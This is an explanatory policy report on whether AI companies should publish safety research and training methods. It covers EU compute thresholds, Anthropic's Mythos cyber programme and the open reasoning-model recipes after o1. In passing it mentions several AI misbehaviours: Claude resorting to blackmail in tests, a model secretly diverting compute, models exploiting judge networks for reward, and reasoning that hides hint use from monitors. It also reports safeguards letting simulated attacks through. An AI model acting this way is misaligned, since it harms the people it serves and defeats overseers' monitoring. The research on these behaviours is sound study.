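Companies also hold back some of their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* states this confidently, based on accounts from current and former staff, but is much less certain about why. It says ordinary reasons probably explain most of it: writing a good paper takes time, companies want their researchers to apply a finding before publishing it, and a lot of useful safety work is engineering that nobody considers worth a paper.

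The main risk the essay describes is "safety hoarding", in which executives delay or suppress research for commercial gain. A company might want to keep a reputation as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before its competitors when regulations tighten. If it has found a safety technique but thinks it too expensive to use, publishing it would lead people to ask why the company isn't using it. Publishing a problem it hasn't solved would also make the company look bad.

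Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have given mixed accounts of how much safety research their companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons, but that the company didn't publish most of their work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it had published most of its research relevant to the risk of extinction, but added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance in several projects when he wanted to publish work that drew attention to such risks. At Anthropic, a researcher asked in late 2023 said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another, asked more recently, said researchers were generally free to publish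 but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are a handful of people, and current employees may be reluctant to criticise their employer.

When a company withholds safety research, its competitors may release models that they could have made safer. Each company has to build its own safety team if it can't use another's results. Outsiders have to guess what the companies are working on. They may repeat work that a company has already done, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is dealing with it. The essay acknowledges that duplication has some value, since an independent team may catch a mistake.

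In the discussion below the essay, one reader doubted that a company could win customers by keeping its research on catastrophic risks secret. A catastrophe would affect everybody, so a customer gains almost nothing by choosing the supplier slightly less likely to cause one. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs the customer money and may also be a warning of something much worse. The reply seems right for some research, and companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep that research secret.

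Another reader said that Anthropic seemed to suffer for publishing what other companies kept quiet, because newspapers vilified Claude after the company reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in tests. Somebody else replied that Anthropic had presented some of Claude's dramatic behaviour as a feature. Anthropic's own document, however, had described the behaviour as concerning. A company's lawyers and press officers might well conclude from this that it is safer not to publish such findings.

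A better argument for withholding some safety research is that it also improves capabilities. One reader gave the example of scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. The effect can be large. RLHF's inventors meant it as a way to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. A rule that companies should publish all their safety research and none of their capability research would therefore leave companies to decide how to classify much of their work.

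AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum partly to share safety information with each other. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement does not appear to cover methods for making models safer. One essayist who had recommended the Forum conceded, after a reader asked about its staff, budget and results, that they had done so without enough independent evidence.

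### Do many eyes make AI safer?

People who want more openness often point to computer security, where specialists have learned to distrust secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military system for secret messages should remain safe even if the enemy steals it. Hall, Mundahl and Park describe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) how this became a general principle in the field, and ask what AI researchers could learn from it.

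Critics of security through secrecy accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this as the main protection. The flaws are still there for an attacker to find, and fewer well-meaning people are looking for them. The opposite approach is called "many eyes", after the idea that if enough people examine a program, somebody will notice each fault.

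Openness has a good record in cryptography. The American standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions that require entrants to publish their full designs. Researchers broke a published scheme called SIDH, and their attack also worked on SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Software companies that once responded to reports of flaws with legal threats now often pay for such reports. Researchers generally tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw.

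Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anybody will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open-source code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix the faults promptly. They also cite a concern that people who benefit from open code have too little incentive to work on it. Even prompt fixes can help attackers, as Epoch AI's researchers found when an open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

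The lesson from security applies much better to AI safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and safety training, than to training methods that improve a model's abilities. A cipher protects information, and publishing its design doesn't give attackers a new capability. Publishing a training method that makes models better at hacking may give them one, and no later fix will remove it from other people's models. Safeguards that work only while outsiders don't understand them will probably fail once an attacker figures them out.

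Companies can reveal a lot about their protections without publishing the details. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, though both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Hall and colleagues recommend another practice from security engineering, stating clearly which threats a system is not designed to withstand. An AI company could do the same for its safety training. Outside researchers would then know where to look for weaknesses, and competitors would learn little about how to build the model.

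Publishing a training method would also bring less scrutiny than publishing a program. Anyone with a laptop can search a program for faults, but testing whether a certain mixture of training makes models deceptive requires training several models. The open recipes of 2025 let outsiders do some of this work on smaller models, but few universities could afford to repeat it on frontier models.

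## What regulators and defenders do not learn

Officials and security teams usually need less detail from AI companies than safety researchers do. They want to know what a system can do, how soon other people will have one like it, and how to prepare. Before a health ministry warns hospitals about automated hacking, it needs to know how reliably a model can break into old hospital software and at what cost. The warning would be the same however the company trained the model. Officials deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would also learn more from testing it than from reading its training recipe.

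Methods matter more when a decision concerns models that officials haven't tested or that nobody has built yet. A legislator writing a rule for future models has to pick a measurable feature that is associated with danger. A regulator deciding whether a company with few chips needs attention has to know whether a technique that needs little computing power could make up for the shortage. Anyone estimating when criminals will have a capability needs to know whether copying it takes a new training run or a few days' work on a downloaded model. Even these people mostly don't need detailed instructions, but they do need to know roughly what kind of method it is, what resources it takes to apply, how much it improves performance and on which tasks.

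### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the main legal test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Because that takes work to establish, the Act has officials presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The accuracy of this presumption depends on the methods developers use.

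*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the threshold was still in force in September 2026. Amendments to the Act took effect that July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that they left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place.

The rule is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. But the number is a good guide to capability only while methods stay much the same. If efficiency triples each year, the rate cited earlier, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024, when the Act came into force, would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold.

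Post-training can cause a similar error much faster. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, and another company fine-tunes it with 1% as much compute. The total is still 5.05 × 10^24 operations. But if the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of five, which Davidson and colleagues found to be fairly ordinary, the model will perform on some tasks like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25.

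The second company probably wouldn't take on a developer's duties either. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company becomes responsible as a provider if it significantly modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, using more than a third of the original training compute indicates a significant change. In the example, that would be about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, or 33 times what the second company used. The Commission could treat a change that used less compute as significant, but it would first have to find out how effective the change was.

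The training-compute count excludes inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or roughly 10^27. To match a model trained at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference.

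This rule of thumb is rough. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques plateau, after which more inference adds little. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research. So two models trained with the same amount of compute can gain very different amounts from more inference, and this may be because one company knows a method that the other doesn't.

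As a possible fix, Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and setting a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. Developers would then have to disclose something about their post-training, though not the recipe. He thinks counting inference directly would be harder, because a model could then move above or below the threshold depending on how people used it.

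Officials also face pressure to raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 public models exceeded it in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. A higher threshold would keep attention on the most advanced models but leave out more of the older capabilities that now take less compute to achieve. The Commission can revise the threshold or add other measures of capability, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, but the Act has no formula for doing so. To set the threshold well, officials would need to know how quickly methods are reducing the compute required, and the companies with the best unpublished methods know most about that.

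The threshold is still useful. The Commission can designate a model that falls below it, and a developer above it can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute to find models that deserve a closer look, then using tests and risk assessments to decide on safeguards. But missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model may go untested, while the harmless one only leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

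### Months when only the company knows

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how secrecy can affect a law while politicians are still writing it. OpenAI kept the model secret for about ten months before announcing it in September 2024. In that time the European Parliament and the member states gave their final approval to the AI Act, with a threshold that did not count inference. If they had known how much a model could improve by reasoning for longer, they could have added a second trigger or asked the Commission to prepare one. They might well have changed nothing, because negotiators had already reached a political deal in December 2023 and few would have wanted to reopen it.

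Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case, and Anthropic was more open about this one. By the time it announced the model on 7 April 2026, Anthropic and many of its partners had been using it to find software flaws for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also mentions continuing discussions with American officials about the model's abilities in attack and defence. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a government that first heard about Mythos from the announcement had 8 to 14 months to prepare, and one told two months earlier would have had 10 to 16.

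Officials could have used the extra time without knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos. They could have paid for engineers to help the volunteers who maintain open-source software, told power and water companies to test security fixes faster, and arranged checks of hospitals' systems. AI Frontiers proposes that the American government require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, and that CAISI test models earlier in their development. An unfinished model may turn out stronger or weaker than early tests suggest, but the tests would still give officials better evidence than a company's own claims. That matters because some people suspected that Anthropic's caution about Mythos was partly marketing.

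A compute threshold can provide some warning too. Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pretraining, before the model exists. This would give warning of a large new training run, but not of a post-training method that needs little compute and suddenly improves an existing model.

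### The method, the model or a forecast

For most people who defend computer systems, access to a model is more useful than knowing the method used to build it. A hospital could not use a frontier training recipe, but it could use the finished model to search its own systems for weaknesses. Many defenders will get neither, but a forecast would still help them judge how urgently they need to take precautions. Anthropic's advice to organisations outside the project recommended familiar ones, such as installing fixes faster, requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping detailed logs.

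Forecasting a model's hacking ability may not require knowing the secret methods behind it. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. People who followed published programming tests therefore had some reason to expect better hacking, though they probably could not have predicted the exact month.

Forecasters need some information about methods when a cheap technique could improve models that people have already downloaded. A company that found such a technique could warn that open models might soon become much better at hacking, and say roughly how much the improvement would cost, without explaining the technique. The warning would still give rivals a hint that such a technique exists.

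A forecast is worth relatively more in biosecurity than in software security, because human vulnerabilities can't be patched the way a browser's can. Governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without access to any frontier model. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest using AI to assess the risks of new compounds, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous ones with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls. The experts would need a capable model for this, probably with fewer safeguards than the public version. A company could give them one while keeping its training methods secret.

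### Who got Mythos

Project Glasswing has been the largest test of giving defenders a model without the method behind it. Anthropic began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. One early find was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

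Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. These are mostly the participants' own counts, but outside specialists checked a sample from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. The model often rated flaws as too severe, but it still found a very large number of serious ones.

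Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which 75, or 14%, had been patched. Many of the reports were recent, which partly explains the delay, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The first group of partners included few organisations in power, water or healthcare. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in those sectors. That brought the total to roughly 200, but the company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

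OpenAI let more people apply when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests and could look for flaws in a finished program without its source code. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* quotes OpenAI describing its approach as "democratized access", but the company still set the conditions and at first limited the most permissive tier to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

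In October Anthropic also adopted a system of tiers and merged Glasswing into it. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work and that approved defenders face fewer blocks.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
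| Red Team | Organisations only, such as security testing firms | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control | Work with the fewest restrictions |

The tiers make a large practical difference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage attacks. The public safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. The Defense tier's safeguards let four succeed and blocked the rest. The Red Team tier's safeguards blocked none, and 34 succeeded. The test covered attacks, so it doesn't show how well the Defense tier works for its intended tasks. But individual researchers can't join the Red Team tier, which would be the best one for testing whether an attacker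 could get through a whole network.

### Should a company choose?

Critics of Glasswing object that it helped organisations that already had strong security teams. Defenders outside the project faced the same threat without the tool, according to a newsletter from the data company HaystackID. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. Partners also had to keep their findings confidential at first. Anthropic relaxed this requirement in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

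The choice of launch partners may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests, since it included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. An independent committee would probably have picked them too, because they maintain software that a vast number of people use, but it might have added a water company sooner.

Anthropic replies that open release would have helped attackers too. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. The slow patching supports this reply, because if anyone could have run Mythos in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while volunteers were still working through the reports.

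That is a good argument against releasing the model to everybody, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have chosen the defenders. A public body could have set the same security requirements and still given more places to hospitals or utilities. Anthropic seems to accept some of this, since it suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run the work. So far the American government has gained more say than any independent body. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic now vets members of the Specialized tier together with the government, which may reassure foreign power grid operators less than American ones.

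Partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the figure comes from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the real total is at least five times higher. Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500. By October there were about 9,300 patches, roughly 7% of the number of reported flaws, though one patch can fix several. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced on-site engineers for infrastructure operators and free scans for open-source projects. Its partners had the model for months but lacked people to check and fix what it found, and a training recipe would not have helped with that.

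### Could officials use the details?

One objection to telling regulators more about methods is that they don't have enough staff to use the information. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The unit responsible has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission itself said its AI safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

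The EU AI Office is adding staff, but slowly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle regulation and advanced models, with about 40 further posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has struggled to fill senior posts but has recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute.

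The objection is sound if "details" means complete recipes. A few dozen people can't review tens of thousands of lines of training code for each of 30 models, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models for the end of 2028. But most of the decisions described above require much less. A company could state in a page or two how much post-training improved its model, what it cost, and whether somebody else could cheaply apply the same technique to a downloaded model. One specialist could use this to decide which models to test first, which matters more when an office can't test them all.

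Officials would also want to check the answers. They could do part of this without learning the method, by running a model with ten and then a hundred times its usual inference compute and comparing the scores. Estimating how much it would cost a competitor to copy the technique is harder and would require staff who had trained models themselves.

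## The open reasoning-model recipes of 2025 as a test

In September 2024 OpenAI announced a model that could reason at length but kept its training method secret. Four months later two Chinese companies published methods that gave similar results. This episode is the best recent test of the claims about delay, concentration of power, research and misuse, because the secrecy had a clear end and other groups then tried to reproduce the results in public.

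### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September. The model tried different approaches and corrected its mistakes in its chain of thought. It solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12%.

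OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but not the algorithm, the training questions or what earned a reward. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison found it frustrating that customers paid for text they could not read.

OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding the model's reasoning, but gave no reason for withholding the training method. Monitoring is a real safety reason, though it has nothing to do with keeping a dangerous method from terrorists. The company wanted to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it could not train that reasoning to look acceptable, and it didn't want to show customers the unedited text.

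Competitors also learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought worked, and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. OpenAI even published complete chains of thought for several problems. A rival unsure whether to use its chips for this approach then had little reason to hesitate.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper describing its method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the release of o1-preview. Moonshot AI published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, the same week. The capability had spread before these papers came out. DeepSeek let the public try a preview of its model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, later that month.

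However, OpenAI had kept o1 to itself for ten months before announcing it, and during that time outsiders heard only rumours of a forerunner called Q*. For about four months after the announcement, they knew what the model could do but not how OpenAI had trained it. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew the technique. If so, OpenAI misjudged how secret its own method was, which is a difficulty for any policy that relies on developers to estimate how soon others will catch up.

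Much of the method was public before January 2025. DeepSeek had described its main algorithm in a paper on mathematics in early 2024. That November the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published Tülu 3, a complete post-training recipe that included reinforcement learning on answers a program could check. That step produced small gains, and the resulting model did not reason like o1. OpenAI knew how far the approach would go with a strong enough model and enough training, and most others apparently did not.

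### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the simpler one, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. The company gave the model questions with checkable answers, had it write 16 answers to each, and adjusted it to make the better answers more likely.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An answer's score counts only in comparison with the other answers to the same question:

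*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *A* is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

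Training then multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and tries to make the result as large as possible. A limit on the ratio and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model stop the model from changing too abruptly. With a limit of 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% more likely does not increase the result any further. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

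An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

DeepSeek deliberately kept the rewards simple. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

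R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, about twice the average of the human competitors. Nobody had given it worked examples of long reasoning. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and start again.

DeepSeek emphasizes an "aha moment" when the word "wait" suddenly became common in the model's reasoning. The sharp increase came after training step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so the longer limit may explain some of the increase.

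R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model in four stages. The table shows the scores after each stage on AIME and on ArenaHard, a test in which another AI model judges responses to open-ended requests.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 53.6 |
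| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with a bonus for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers | 79.8 | 92.3 |

The four stages added less than two points in mathematics but made the model far more useful to ordinary people. In the last stage, DeepSeek used neural networks as judges only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer encouraged the model to exploit them.

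The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) puts the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on H800 chips. That excludes the base model, V3. DeepSeek's earlier report put V3's main training run at about $5.6 million, so the reasoning training cost about 5% as much. Neither figure covers salaries or all the failed experiments.

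### What DeepSeek kept back

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, along with six smaller models that it trained on R1's outputs. It also released code for running the models and a sample of its data. It did not release its training code, the full set of questions or the 800,000 examples.

DeepSeek also published its method in two stages. The January paper explained the algorithm and the rewards but left out most of the settings. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that peer reviewers got DeepSeek to add technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. These details appeared with the Nature article on 17 September, eight months after the model's release.

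The Nature supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, as well as programming problems. It also gives minor-looking settings that affect the results. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, for example, DeepSeek capped the increase in the probability ratio at 10 instead of something like 0.2, so an answer could become eleven times as likely before the cap applied. DeepSeek warns that a low cap makes the model worse and a high one makes training unstable, yet an employee could pass on the value it chose in one sentence.

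Some of the most useful disclosures concern failures. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using the kind of tree search that made computers good at the board game Go, but could not get either to work well at scale. Its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed too. Moonshot's paper described a method that also used neither step-by-step rewards nor tree search. A competitor who read both papers could save months of expensive experiments, which gives a company a reason to keep its failures secret even when it publishes its successes.

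### Replications and fuller releases

Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project in late January to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out. In February it published 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, and in May it published a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. Open-R1 published its data and code, but it trained the model on R1's outputs, so it reproduced the distillation and not the reinforcement learning that had produced R1.

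*DAPO* (2025), by researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a better test of the published recipe. They applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the trained model scored only 30 on the 2024 AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. The researchers complained that important details of both o1 and R1 were missing, and set out to find their own.

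The group reached 50 by making four changes. It let unlikely answers gain probability more easily, gave every word in a long answer equal weight, softened the penalty for exceeding the length limit, and discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since it learns nothing from them. The last change raised the score from 42 to 50. The group published its code and 17,000 training questions in March, less than two months after R1.

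Ai2 went further and made the whole history of its models public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released weights, data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate versions, and used Tülu 3's methods for post-training. *Olmo 3*, from the end of 2025, did the same for reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on reasoning tests, after training on a sixth as much text.

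| Model or project | Method described | Weights | Training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | In a few sentences | No | No | No |
| Kimi k1.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, more fully from September 2025 | Yes | A sample | No |
| Open-R1 | Yes | Yes | Post-training data | Yes |
| DAPO | Yes | Yes | Post-training data | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Yes | Post-training data | Yes |
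| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | From every stage | Yes |

Even a complete recipe can take a lot of computing power to follow. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, generating synthetic training data for the models took about 4.9 million processor hours on Frontier, an American government supercomputer. That is more than thirty times the hours DeepSeek reported for R1's post-training, although the chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

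### Who gained, and from what

Anyone who could run R1 had a strong reasoning model, and people with a single good graphics card could run its smaller, weaker versions. Most of these people never needed the recipe. Comparing results for Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that DeepSeek and the DAPO group both used, helps show what the recipe added.

| Route | AIME 2024 | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, first attempt by the DAPO group | 30 | The public algorithm and a lot of chips |
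| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47 | The same, plus settings DeepSeek had not yet published |
| DAPO | 50 | The same, plus four improvements |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help |

Distillation scored much higher than reinforcement learning and used less computation. It took two or three passes over the examples, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the same model ran for over 10,000 steps. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained with reinforcement learning alone needs enormous computing power and may still do worse than one that copies a stronger model. These scores come from a test with only 30 problems, but DeepSeek found the same order on its science and programming tests.

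For somebody with few chips, the weights mattered much more than the method. R1's weights let anybody generate new examples on any subject and train a smaller model on them. The recipe mainly helped organisations that already had a strong base model and hundreds of processors, such as ByteDance, one of the largest technology companies in China. This fits the earlier argument that publishing a method narrows the gap between rich developers more than the gap between them and everyone else.

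It also shows that publishing an idea but withholding the settings hardly slows professionals. Without the missing details, one well-equipped group initially fell 17 points short, but it made up the difference in weeks. A less experienced group might have taken much longer or given up, so withholding the settings can still keep amateurs out for a while.

OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not stop DeepSeek from roughly matching it with R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1, though o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs. OpenAI made this harder by hiding o1's chain of thought, but DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it says was unintentional.

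DeepSeek tried to rule out the possibility that its method worked only because the base model had already seen such reasoning. It repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public. The result scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method clearly works without examples from o1, but 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much V3 owed to text from other companies' models. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, who had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, said publicly that DeepSeek had found some of o1's core ideas independently.

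### Research that needed the recipe

Two scientists who reviewed DeepSeek's Nature paper welcomed the company's openness. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms. Lewis Tunstall told Scientific American that a system's risks are very hard to evaluate when companies don't share much of how they made it. Tunstall works at Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, but later studies give his claim some support.

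In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, from March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues found a flaw in GRPO, the reinforcement learning formula DeepSeek had published. GRPO divides an answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a milder penalty per word than a short one, and the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. They also found that DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning, so some of the reflection that had seemed to emerge during training was already there. They needed the published formula for the first finding and the base model's weights for the second.

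In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other model families did not benefit in this way. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something that Qwen had already learned. DAPO and many other replications also used Qwen models, so abilities credited to the recipe may have come from Alibaba's pretraining.

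Researchers would have to search Qwen's pretraining data to find out what it had learned beforehand, but Alibaba has not published that data. Ai2 made a version of Olmo 3 for this kind of question by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero, and published all of the base model's training data.

Other safety research needed only a model whose reasoning was visible. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it in their chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they reported that R1 did so 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. This matters for anyone who hopes to detect misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought. Outsiders could have run this test on R1 even if DeepSeek had never published its method, but not on o1,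 because OpenAI hid its chain of thought.

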